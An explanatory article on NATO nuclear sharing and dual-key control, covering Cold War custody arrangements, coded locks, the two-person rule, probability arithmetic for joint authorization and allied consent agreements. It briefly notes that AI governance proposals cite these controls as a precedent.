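# Dual-key control in NATO nuclear sharing as a model of distributed authorization

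## How dual-key control works and where it came from

Nuclear sharing is the NATO practice of storing US nuclear weapons in allied countries and preparing allied forces to deliver them in war. The United States owns and guards the bombs, while the ally provides the aircraft and pilots. A shared strike therefore needs both governments to act, and neither can take the other's step for it. Such an arrangement is commonly called dual-key control, after the physical keys that British and American officers held at missile sites in England around 1960. Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence now cite nuclear controls of this kind as a precedent for making a dangerous act depend on several parties.

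### The problem of the late 1950s

The United States committed nuclear weapons to NATO in July 1953, and the first warheads reached Europe in September 1954 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*). NATO strategy soon relied heavily on them to stop a larger Soviet army from overrunning the continent. The allies on whose land that war would be fought wanted a role in the nuclear side of it.

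The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 increased European allies' demand for access to nuclear weapons. It showed that Soviet missiles would be able to strike the United States, and Europeans had good reason to doubt that an American president would accept that risk on their behalf. West Germany was the hardest case. According to Van Hooft (2026), in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*, its government could not accept complete dependence on Washington because any escalation would destroy German territory, but its neighbours found a German bomb unthinkable so soon after the Second World War. The Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson administrations all considered ways of supplying European allies with nuclear weapons.

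In peacetime, US law reserved custody of nuclear warheads, meaning physical possession and guarding, to US personnel. The host nation is the ally on whose territory the weapons are kept and whose forces would deliver them. It could own the missile or the aircraft, train the crews and build the base, but the warhead had to stay in US custody until the president made it available. That decision is called release, and it is distinct from the decision to use the weapon.

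### Thor in Britain

Thor was an American ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed in principle at Bermuda in March 1957 that British forces would operate it. Control of the launch was a main concern in the long negotiations that followed.

Some of the pressure for a British key was domestic. Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* describes a Conservative government under attack from the Labour opposition over how little it knew about, or controlled, US nuclear operations on British soil. The government asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". A draft of late January 1958 set out a dual-key procedure for the first time, and on 22 February the British and US governments signed the agreement, which made launching a joint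 decision.

Sixty missiles went to twenty sites, three to each. The Royal Air Force (RAF) manned every squadron, and American custodial officers controlled the warheads. Launch orders reached the squadrons through two separate lines at once, one from the US Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division and the other from the British Air Ministry through Bomber Command. During the 15-minute countdown, the crew checked the equipment and targeting data, rolled back the shelter and raised the missile, loaded the fuel, and switched the missile to its own power. The officers turned their keys only after authenticated launch codes had arrived.

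The RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. If only the RAF officer had turned his key, the missile would have flown with an unarmed warhead. It would not have left its pad without that key. The machinery therefore gave each government a veto, the power to prevent a nuclear strike by withholding consent.

The need for readiness conflicted with the custody rule almost at once. The first plan kept the warheads in central storage. Making the force ready would have taken 57 hours from a store at Lakenheath, or 24 hours from stores at the main bases, and British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. With warheads already fitted, the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. In May 1960 it was decided to fit them, although American custody then amounted to little more than holding one firing key.

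Thor was a bilateral arrangement between the United States and Britain. Its American chain of command ran through Strategic Air Command and did not include the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior military commander and always a US officer. The Thor agreements still served as a precedent for the missiles that NATO took under its own command. Britain judged Thor too vulnerable and too costly to keep, and the last missiles came off operational duty in August 1963.

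### The NATO stockpile and the Jupiter missiles

In December 1957, while London and Washington were still bargaining over Thor, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, accepted a broader scheme proposed by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff for nuclear stockpiles in Europe. Kristensen and colleagues call it NATO's first formal nuclear arrangement. The United States kept custody of the weapons, and only the president could authorize their launch, though he could delegate authority to use them in war to SACEUR. Warheads and delivery vehicles had to stay apart until the United States released the warheads, after which the weapons came under NATO control.

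At least one American custodian had to stay with the weapons at all times, including during transport and after loading onto an aircraft. The ally was responsible for protecting the site. Practice fell short of these rules in places, and from 1962 the United States began fitting the weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent arming until someone enters the right code.

The United States extended the scheme to Italy, which received 30 Jupiter missiles, and Turkey, which received 15. The ally owned the missile, but the warhead remained American property in American custody, as US law required, and a US key was needed to enable it. Unlike Thor, Jupiter came under SACEUR, an American general in a NATO post, so the president's release went through him before it reached the allied launch site.

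The arrangement spread to artillery, short-range rockets, anti-aircraft missiles and aircraft bombs. At its peak in 1971, the American stockpile in Europe held more than 7,000 nuclear weapons. By then the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also accommodated the arrangement. During the treaty negotiations, Soviet diplomats made clear in 1966 that they did not object to NATO's consultation and planning, and the United States assured them that it would never give up its veto over the launch of its own weapons. The two governments then drafted the treaty's first two articles together, in language that allowed NATO's existing practice to continue.

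Starting in 1991, the United States withdrew all its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons from Europe and left about 700 gravity bombs. Sharing has since involved only bombs and aircraft, so it no longer uses a launch key.

### A shared strike today

Three layers of agreement govern each host's role. The first, made under section 144b of the US Atomic Energy Act, covers the exchange of atomic information and has to go before Congress. The second, a stockpile agreement, covers storage, custody, security and release. The third is a technical agreement on procedure, signed by the two air forces. The details are highly classified, although Kristensen and colleagues list four codenames: Pine Cone for the Belgian agreement, Toy Chest for the Dutch, Toolchest for the German and Stone Ax for the Italian. The public record therefore gives only the outline of a strike, and the exact order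 of loading, unlocking and handover may differ from the one below.

1. In peacetime the weapon, a B61 gravity bomb, lies in a vault in the concrete floor of an aircraft shelter on the host's air base. Each vault holds up to four bombs and works like a lift. A US Air Force munitions support squadron guards and maintains the weapons.
2. In a crisis the allies consult, and the US president decides whether to release the weapon.
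3. If the president does so, the order goes to the American squadron on the base. The squadron raises the bomb from the vault, and US personnel supply the code that unlocks it.
4. On American instructions the squadron transfers custody to the host's air force, whose aircraft carries the bomb.
5. The host's government orders its crew to fly the mission, and the pilot takes off for a target within NATO's plan.

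NATO rehearses this every year in an exercise called Steadfast Noon. The 2026 exercise began in Italy in October with forces from 17 countries. Forces News' *Unity and resolve* reported that no live weapons were fired. According to Σταύρου's *Steadfast Noon 2026* (2026), one aim is to practise moving weapons safely from the underground stores to the aircraft.

In this sequence, the American side still has a lock that a foreign crew cannot open without a code, but the host country has no physical key like the RAF officer's. The host instead provides a trained crew and an aircraft wired and certified for the B61, and its government must give the crew an order. The government can refuse by withholding that order. Van Hooft argues that these weapons are less likely to be used because both the US president and European leaders must give permission.

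### Weapons and hosts in 2026

Governments do not publish the size of the stockpile, so estimates come from outside analysts. In 2023 Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 100 bombs on six bases in five countries. In spring 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* estimated 100 to 120 bombs on six or seven bases, with Britain as a possible sixth country. But in *FT article on expanding NATO nuclear sharing*, the defence analyst who writes as walberque (2026) states that bombs went to RAF Lakenheath in Britain in July 2023. The table combines the 2023 weapon estimates with his account of the aircraft and crews in 2026.

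| Base | Estimated bombs (2023) | Aircraft | Who would fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | F-16 | Belgium |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | Tornado | Germany |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Tornado, with F-35A arriving | Italy |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | F-35A | Netherlands |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | F-16 | United States |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | none stationed | US or other allied aircraft flying in |
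| Lakenheath, Britain | no estimate | F-15E and F-35A | United States |

Only the first four bases fit the full description of dual-key control. At Aviano, Incirlik and Lakenheath, the host country provides the base, but its pilots would not deliver the bombs. According to the 2023 estimates, the four bases with host crews held 40 to 60 bombs, and Aviano and Incirlik together held another 40 to 60. So about half of the American bombs in Europe were at bases where host crews would not deliver them.

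Both the bomb and the aircraft are changing. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) reports that the B61-12, a version of the bomb with a guided tail kit, completed production and forward deployment in 2024. Older aircraft can carry it only as an unguided bomb, and every host except Turkey is buying the F-35A, a stealth fighter that can use the guidance. Dutch F-35As took over the nuclear role in June 2024. Germany is further behind, and Lrytas' *NATO pradėjo kasmetines branduolines pratybas, kuriose dalyvauja 17 šalių pajėgos* (2026) reported that it sent three Tornados to the October 2026 exercise. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35As, which will give RAF aircraft a nuclear role from the early 2030s, their first since 1998.

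### The talks on new hosts

On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Washington was open to placing nuclear weapons or the aircraft that carry them in more European countries, and that Poland and the Baltic states were interested. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) cited an unnamed source from that story who said an agreement was not imminent. Within a day, Poland and Lithuania confirmed that they were in talks, according to ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026). Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, spoke of an important role for his country, but Poland denied any plan to host the weapons.

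A country can host US nuclear bombs without flying the aircraft that would deliver them, or fly the aircraft without hosting the bombs. Artur Kacprzyk of the Polish Institute of International Affairs told the Associated Press that the United States had repeatedly called weapons in NATO's eastern members too provocative for Russia. He described a middle course, "nuclear sharing light", in which Polish aircraft would be certified to carry US bombs stored farther west, as a reserve in case German or Dutch aircraft were lost. Walberque thinks this is far more likely than new storage sites, since a new site would need both the agreement that goes before Congress and a stockpile agreement, while certifying more F-35As would need at most a modified agreement between air forces. By his count, the four hosts that fly the mission and Britain have 213 F-35As in service or on order for it. His figures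 for eight other allies, including Canada and Poland, total another 355 to 391.

This lighter kind of sharing would add a third government to an authorization process designed for two. If a Polish crew collected a bomb from a Dutch base, the United States would still have to release the bomb and Poland would have to order the flight, but the Netherlands would also have a say over what left its territory.

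NATO defence ministers agreed at their June meeting in Brussels on plans to modernize the alliance's nuclear capabilities, as Europe Sun's *NATO Moves to Upgrade Nuclear Forces* reported. Poland's position then became less clear. In late August Zalewski said Poland was not interested in keeping warheads on its soil, and the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, contradicted him the next day, according to PCh24.pl's *Kosiniak-Kamysz dementuje słowa zastępcy. Polska jednak chce udziału w programie atomowym* (2026). In October the minister went further, saying Warsaw planned to join the American sharing programme and develop its nuclear dialogue with France, as Коммерсантъ's *В Польше заявили о намерении участвовать в ядерных программах США и Франции* (2026) reported. РБК-Україна's *Польща має намір розмістити у себе ядерну зброю США та Франції* (2026) interpreted his remarks as a wish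 to host both countries' weapons. Joining the programme could equally mean providing certified aircraft without hosting bombs, and either arrangement would need Washington's consent.

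## Dual-key control compared with the two-person rule and coded locks

An American bomb in a Dutch or German vault is subject to dual-key control, a coded lock known as a permissive action link, and the two-person rule. These controls guard against different dangers, though people often confuse them, partly because two of them involved pairs of keys. The two-person rule bars any individual from carrying out a critical act alone. The coded lock stops anyone who has the weapon but not the code, including an ally or a thief, from using it. Dual-key control stops either government from using the shared weapon without the other.

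### The two-person rule

Minuteman is an American intercontinental missile kept in underground silos. At the former base in South Dakota, two officers in a buried launch control center were responsible for ten missiles. According to the National Park Service's *Missileers*, each officer coming on duty put a padlock on the red metal box that held the launch keys, so neither could open it alone. If a launch order arrived, both had to agree it was authentic. They then opened the box, took one key each and turned the keys at the same moment. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* states that the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both.

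The Air Force also guarded against two officers acting together by requiring a second "vote" from another control center or an airborne command post before their missiles could launch. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile National Historic Site* describes a "no-lone zone" that began at a yellow line on the floor. Nobody could cross the line without a companion or observer able to recognize erratic behaviour or sabotage. In later years the crew also had to enter an unlock code before launch.

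Everyone in this chain took orders from one president, who alone could authorize a launch. The officers checked that the order was genuine, but the procedure gave them no say in whether it was wise. The rule protects against a deranged or disloyal officer, but not against a mistaken order from the president.

When no order has come from above, the same kind of rule can leave the decision to the people present. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, the three senior officers aboard had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. His refusal prevented the launch, but all three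 officers served in the same navy, so no second government had a say.

### Weak custody in Europe

In 1960 Congress worried instead that an allied army or government might take an American weapon and use it. Defense officials had assured Congress in 1958 that nuclear components would stay in American custody, separate from the aircraft or missile that would carry them.

The military could keep that promise in substance for slower weapons. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the procedure for short-range rockets such as the Honest John. Even after crews had joined warhead and rocket, an American custodian kept a vital part, such as the arming plug, until an authenticated order arrived. The Thor and Jupiter missiles had to react too quickly for this procedure, so American custody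 depended on one launch key and an agreement between governments. In January 1960, SACEUR decided to put NATO's strike forces on "Quick Reaction Alert", with complete nuclear weapons aboard allied aircraft and missiles.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw nuclear matters for Congress. Defense officials conceded to its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, that the two keys gave joint control of the missile, but maintained that the American custodian still had full possession of the warhead because he had overriding control of the launch. Ramey, the committee's staff director, disagreed. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, he argued that the United States had joint custody at most, and complained that the committee was not officially told of the arrangement until it asked. He also wrote that "fictions" about custody had grown up between the Atomic Energy Commission,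 the civilian agency that built the warheads, and the Defense Department. The two-key arrangement raised the question of whether American custody of weapons in allied hands was a similar fiction.

Late in 1960 a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield toured nuclear sites in Europe and called the custody system "fictional". An account quoted in *Nuclear Command and Control* describes alert aircraft on runways in Germany and Turkey with usable nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry at the German field said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

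Turkey caused particular alarm because its army had overthrown the government that year. According to an account posted by the National Security Archive (2019), the committee's staff told the State Department they feared that coup leaders could seize poorly protected weapons and threaten their rivals with them. The staff also said that General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country. Norstad denied this, saying that officers had only checked that the standing evacuation plans were up to date and that he had not known of the check at the time. The near-evacuation is therefore doubtful, but there was concern about Turkey even before the coup. In 1959 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, had warned that Jupiter missiles would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war in haste or by mistake.

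In its report, the subcommittee expressed serious doubt that the alert procedures were consistent with American law. Its recommendations included a permissive action link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

### Kennedy's halt and Memorandum 160

The report arrived early in 1961, as John F. Kennedy's new administration was reviewing nuclear policy. In February the acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission held back a round of deployments that President Eisenhower had authorized in his last days in office. In May Kennedy allowed the deployments for American forces but no more for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, kept the halt in place until plans for the locks were under way.

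US officials did not wait for the locks before ending the halt on warhead shipments to Europe. Notes of a meeting on 1 May, *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), record that Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced the decision. About 500 warheads had gone to Europe before the halt, and the total for allied forces would rise to about 1,580 by July. Kennedy had ordered top priority for fitting locks, starting with Jupiter missiles, but Gilpatric admitted that the new warheads would be sent before the locks were fitted. Officials at the meeting also wanted no detailed publicity about custody on alert aircraft, at least until the lock had made that custody "more effective".

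The military had been hard to persuade. National Security Archive notes reprinted by OpEdNews describe a 1961 paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff found the existing arrangements satisfactory. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, had a different reservation, which was that a lock could not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main motive for doing so. Any coded lock still protects only against use, so preventing theft depends on guards and vaults.

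Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him the technical options on 29 May 1962. Wiesner listed four aims that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. It could protect a weapon from a single psychotic individual.
2. It could satisfy the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. It could prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces under high tension or in combat.
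4. It could make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Existing measures already met the first aim at least in part. The fourth could not be met in 1962 because it required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. For most bombs and the longer-range missiles, the available equipment was an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some older bombs would get a combination lock covering the socket for the arming plug, and the plugs for these and for short-range weapons would go into safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner expected this equipment to deter unauthorized use by troops holding the weapons. He then gave Kennedy five versions of the program.

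| Alternative | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Alternative III plus US weapons committed to NATO, except those on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
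| V | Alternative IV plus US weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option on 6 June, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It covered weapons for both American and allied forces. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority. Even so, in 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that many tactical weapons still had no coded lock, and fitting the rest took about two more years.

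Writers disagree about whom the lock was mainly meant to stop. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies, and identifies allies as the original motivation. *Nuclear Command and Control* instead holds that the administration presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, while a deranged officer came first on Wiesner's list. The order of the list is weak evidence, since Wiesner ranked by technical difficulty. The inspection and the halt on weapons for allied forces both fit Bellovin's view better. Still, Alternative III would have locked every weapon assigned to an ally for less than half the money, so by June 1962 Kennedy was clearly willing to pay for control over his own forces too.

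### Whose key the lock strengthened

Before the lock, the American half of dual-key control on an alert airfield could depend on one sentry. Afterwards, a foreign pilot who took off without permission would be carrying a bomb he could not arm. The protection this added depended on where the Americans kept the code. Wiesner noted in the White House memo that any level of command could hold it, even the American custodian at the site. In an emergency, he wrote, releasing the code to that custodian would restore the readiness that existed before the lock. But control at the site could then depend on one person again, since anyone who overpowered or persuaded the custodian might get the code.

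The host country gained no equivalent device. If American personnel removed a bomb from a vault in Belgium and loaded it onto an American aircraft, nothing in the weapon would require Belgian consent, whatever the political consequences of ignoring a Belgian objection.

The rule that later guided American weapon design has the same gap. *Nuclear Command and Control* states it as "authorization, environment, intent". A warhead should detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorized its use, its sensors have detected the expected conditions, such as free fall, and the officer in command of the aircraft or unit has unambiguously ordered it. In a shared strike, the United States would provide the authorization and the allied pilot would provide the intent. The mechanism has no separate step for the host government's decision, which affects the bomb only through the orders that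 the pilot obeys.

### The arithmetic of joint approval

A second key makes wrongful use less likely, but it also makes a valid order easier to block. Suppose a strike would be wrong, and each party has a 0.01 probability of approving it by mistake. If their errors are independent, the probability that both approve is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is a hundredth of the risk with one key.

Independence is a strong assumption, however, because two allied governments may be looking at the same radar track or reading the same intelligence report. Suppose there is a 0.005 chance that one false warning deceives both, and that otherwise they err independently as before. The chance of a wrongful joint approval becomes 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001, or about 0.0051, which is some fifty times the earlier figure, almost entirely because of the shared warning. A single party exposed to the same warning would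 wrongly approve with a probability of about 0.015, so the second key cuts the risk only by a factor of about three.

Suppose each party has a 5% chance of being unavailable when a valid order has to go out, because an attack has killed its leaders or cut its communications. The chance that both are available is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the order fails 9.75% of the time, compared with 5% with a single key.

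A quorum rule lets any k of n key-holders authorize an act. If each approves by mistake with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of a wrongful authorization is the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j parties from n. When two of three must approve and p is 0.01, this chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. A valid order fails only if at least two of the three are unavailable. If each is unavailable with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

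| Rule | Wrongful approval, independent errors | Wrongful approval, with a shared false warning | Valid order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 0.01 | 0.015 | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.0001 | 0.0051 | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0053 | 0.7% |
| Three of three | 0.000001 | 0.0050 | 14.3% |

The inputs are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values. A two-of-three rule keeps most of the protection of requiring two keys out of two and blocks far fewer valid orders. If a false warning can deceive everyone, the joint rules differ little in safety, and a third mandatory key mostly adds delay. A single event can also stop all parties from responding. If there were a 2% chance that an attack would put them all out of contact at once, the two-of-three rule would block 2.7% of valid orders instead of 0.7%.

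Nuclear sharing could not simply adopt a two-of-three rule, even though that rule looks better in the arithmetic. No party would have a veto, so two European allies could outvote the United States over its own weapon, which American law does not allow. The keys are also not interchangeable, since a Dutch minister cannot supply the American code and an American officer cannot order a Dutch pilot to fly. In the arithmetic, every missing approval of a valid order counts as a failure, but a host may value the arrangement precisely because it lets the host refuse an order that Washington considers valid.

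If a surprise attack killed everyone entitled to authorize retaliation, a lock whose code came from London could leave Britain's own missile submarines unable to fire. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the British therefore keep the arming material in safes aboard, under the control of the boat's officers, with a letter of instructions from the prime minister. If the officers agree, they can fire. Britain thus relies more on agreement among several members of one crew, and accepts a higher risk of misuse than it would with a central code.

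### Checks that failed together

In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours. A crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was preparing cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana and loaded six that still carried live warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists the checks that should have caught the mistake:

- Handlers in the storage area were supposed to inspect every missile against a schedule, but the schedule was out of date.
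- The ground crew was supposed to wait until that inspection was finished, and did not.
- The same crew was supposed to look through small glass portholes to see whether the warheads were real, and did not.
- The driver called in the identification numbers to a control center, where nobody checked them.
- The navigator inspected the aircraft before take-off but did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles.

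The aircraft flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded for nine hours before a ground crew came to unload it and discovered the warheads.

If five people each independently miss an error one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. At Minot the misses had a common cause, because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. If there is even a one-in-fifty chance that a whole team is following such a shortcut, the true risk is about two thousand times the calculated one. The chapter also describes a problem familiar from medicine, in which people take less care because they expect someone else to catch the mistake. Adding a checker can therefore make the existing checkers less reliable.

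Minot was a failure of handling and accounting. Nobody tried to arm or use the warheads, so it is not evidence that a launch procedure would fail in the same way, but it is relevant to the assumption behind the figure of 0.0001. Two governments with separate air forces are less likely than members of one ground crew to follow the same faulty checklist, but each could still rely on the other's check. A president might release a weapon more readily believing that the host can refuse to fly, while the host's ministers might take the release as proof that Washington has already checked the warning.

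## How far the host's consent limits nuclear use

A host government can keep its own pilots on the ground, but the United States has other nuclear weapons and other crews. What the host can stop, or start, depends on which of these powers it holds:

- the power to refuse to deliver a shared weapon with its own aircraft and crews
- the power to prevent American forces from using other nuclear weapons from its territory, or against targets on it
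- the power to compel the United States to use a weapon that Washington would rather hold back.

Dual-key control gives the host only the power to refuse delivery. If the Dutch government refused, an American crew could still take off from Aviano and an American submarine could still fire. The Dutch also could not force a strike, because only the US president can release the bombs.

Even the host government's power to refuse depends on its control of its own forces. In war, allied squadrons would fight under SACEUR. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, describes a fear in the late 1950s that European units might use nuclear weapons on SACEUR's orders without asking their own governments. In 1967 West Germany proposed that its government should have to confirm any selective nuclear use by German forces under SACEUR's command.

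Allies who wanted to limit what American forces did with American weapons had to negotiate, and they obtained at most a promise of consultation or joint decision. Under consultation, the United States would hear an ally's view before deciding but would not need its agreement. Under joint decision, both governments had to agree. Joint control would have added a key, or another step in the firing procedure, that each government could use to enforce that promise.

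### Italy and Norway

Italy's Jupiter missiles were under dual-key control. In 1959 the Italian government told parliament that its consent would be needed to use them. According to De Andreis in *The Nuclear Debate in Italy*, it refused to show the Senate the agreement. The government then asked for the same right of consent over the other American weapons going into storage in Italy.

The United States resisted giving Italy a written right of consent. In July 1961 the US State Department (1961) told its embassy in Rome to argue that Italy already had a real voice through NATO's procedures. The department feared that other allies would ask for equal treatment. It also expected a written right to lead to demands for physical controls to enforce it, which could slow NATO's forces in an emergency.

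The embassy was not convinced by these arguments either. In September the US Embassy in Rome (1961) reported that Italy had let weapons in under informal arrangements, and had accepted American ones at Aviano without even informal approval. It warned that a refusal now would arouse suspicion and that Italy could retaliate by restricting storage space. The ambassador agreed with General Norstad that Washington could not legitimately deny the request, though Norstad preferred to offer "consultation" instead of "agreement".

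The final text kept the stronger word, "agreement". In notes dated 13 January 1962, which the embassy sent home in *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (1962), the two governments accepted that a decision to use the weapons would be taken "only in agreement" with both. Each would judge based on the circumstances and its duty under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty to help an ally under attack. Michaels treats the deal as covering all nuclear weapons based in Italy, though the notes refer to the stockpile for NATO forces.

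Italy had won a promise that went well beyond the right to keep its own crews at home, but it had not won a new key. Under the stockpile agreement of the same date, forces would use released weapons according to SACEUR's procedures, with no separate step for the Italian government. The promise also did not cover weapons that American forces fired from elsewhere.

In 1960 Norway, worried about weapons landing on its territory, asked for a rule barring allied forces from using atomic weapons against targets on Norwegian land or in Norwegian waters without its government's approval. Norstad replied that a commander would obtain prior approval "to the maximum practicable extent". That left the commander to judge what was practicable, so the assurance did not give Norway a veto.

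The United States deployed nuclear weapons in some countries whose governments it believed it did not need to consult at all. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) covers these deployments and describes a Kennedy-era document about which governments Washington had to consult before using nuclear weapons.

### West Germany

West Germany had the most to lose from a nuclear war in Europe, and it mostly asked to be consulted. In 1967 it wanted to be told immediately whenever SACEUR requested nuclear weapons for use from or on German soil, and to hold joint consultations before any release. It reached a consultation agreement with President Johnson and later sought reassurance from President Nixon that it would have a chance to influence the decision.

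Within NATO, Bonn insisted that host countries have a "special influence". A year later the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of those most directly affected. These were the countries on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, those supplying the warheads, and those supplying or manning the aircraft or missiles. The United States therefore qualified too, as the owner of the warheads. The formula did not cover what would happen if Bonn and Washington disagreed.

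A more explicit 1971 agreement with Britain required the prime minister to consult the chancellor directly before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but it did not require the chancellor's agreement. France did not promise to consult West Germany until 1986, although the Pluton missiles it deployed from 1974 had such a short range that their likely targets were in West Germany. The two governments had still not settled how the consultation would work when the Cold War ended.

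### Britain and the cruise missiles

Britain already had an agreement with the United States that using American weapons based there would be a joint decision. By 1961 the understanding was that the president and prime minister would decide by speaking personally, and the secret Murphy-Dean Agreement set out the procedure.

The planned arrival of American ground-launched cruise missiles in late 1983 revived demands for a dual key. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, told Parliament that Britain had owned and operated the Thor missiles, whereas the United States would own and operate the new ones (Hansard, 1983). According to another Hansard answer, the allies had considered and rejected a dual key when NATO decided on the deployment in December 1979. But about 35 Conservative MPs signed a motion calling for one, and Margaret Thatcher's ministers discussed it again on 8 March 1983.

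The UK Cabinet minutes *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983) record several reasons for refusing a dual key. Ministers thought any dual-key system would deter less than a single key. Asking for one would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States rather than secure its help, and might damage cooperation on Trident, Britain's next submarine missile. Italy would then want a key too. West Germany could not politically accept even an indirect share in controlling missiles able to reach the Soviet Union, and would take them only if another European country did so on similar terms. A British key could therefore cause the whole deployment to fail.

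Ministers did not think a president would ignore the promise of a joint decision. They also noted that if he expected Britain to refuse, he had "many alternative weapons" under sole American control. A British key could have kept the missiles in Britain from being fired, but the United States could still have started a nuclear war with those other weapons.

British ministers had been saying in public that joint decision meant "joint control", and Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, told the British that the phrase was causing great concern in Washington. The British also wanted a joint decision before the missiles left their bases, since crews would normally disperse them before firing. The Americans saw dispersal as a way to protect the missiles, and therefore as a matter for military commanders.

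At a second meeting, on 28 March, ministers accepted that SACEUR could disperse the missiles in an emergency. The UK Cabinet minutes also record Heseltine's suggestion that the Royal Air Force officer accompanying the missiles, and the police at the bases, should report any dispersal to London at once so that the government could try to have the order changed. Britain would not tell the Americans about these instructions.

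On 12 May Thatcher assured Parliament, as Hansard records, that no nuclear weapon would be fired from British territory without the prime minister's agreement. This veto rested on her promise, and no device enforced it. It had some practical support because moving the missiles to their firing areas needed British cooperation, which a 1985 report to the US Senate, cited by Michaels, described as "an effective potential veto". But the missiles could technically be fired from inside their bases. Italian ministers also claimed a sort of dual key over the cruise missiles in Sicily, but De Andreis reports that the claim met strong scepticism.

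### The Athens Guidelines

These bilateral deals did not settle what the alliance as a whole would do. In early 1962, NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, suggested weighted voting or a decision by a restricted group of members, but the United States accepted neither. Discussion of his report at Athens that May led to guidelines, which NATO counts among its first efforts to build consensus on nuclear policy. Under the guidelines, the consultation members could expect depended on the kind of Soviet attack.

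| Soviet action | Consultation before NATO used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on NATO | Possibilities "extremely limited" |
| Large-scale conventional attack | "Anticipated" |
| A more ambiguous attack that threatened allied forces and territory and that conventional forces could not hold | Decision "subject to prior consultation" in the North Atlantic Council |

The promise to consult was weakest in the most urgent situations, and in all cases it applied only "time and circumstances permitting". According to the 1985 Senate report, this qualifier meant that consultation was not mandatory and that the chain of command could release the weapons without it. In practice, the government deciding whether to strike would also decide whether there was time to consult.

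The guidelines did not set a procedure. According to a US Defense Department analysis written two months later, SACEUR would receive his authorization from "unspecified NATO authorities". Norstad believed that the North Atlantic Council would decide once the president had released the weapons, but he later suggested that he would have spoken to the relevant governments one by one. When asked during a 1966 exercise what he did with requests for nuclear release, his successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, said he put them on the secretary general's desk.

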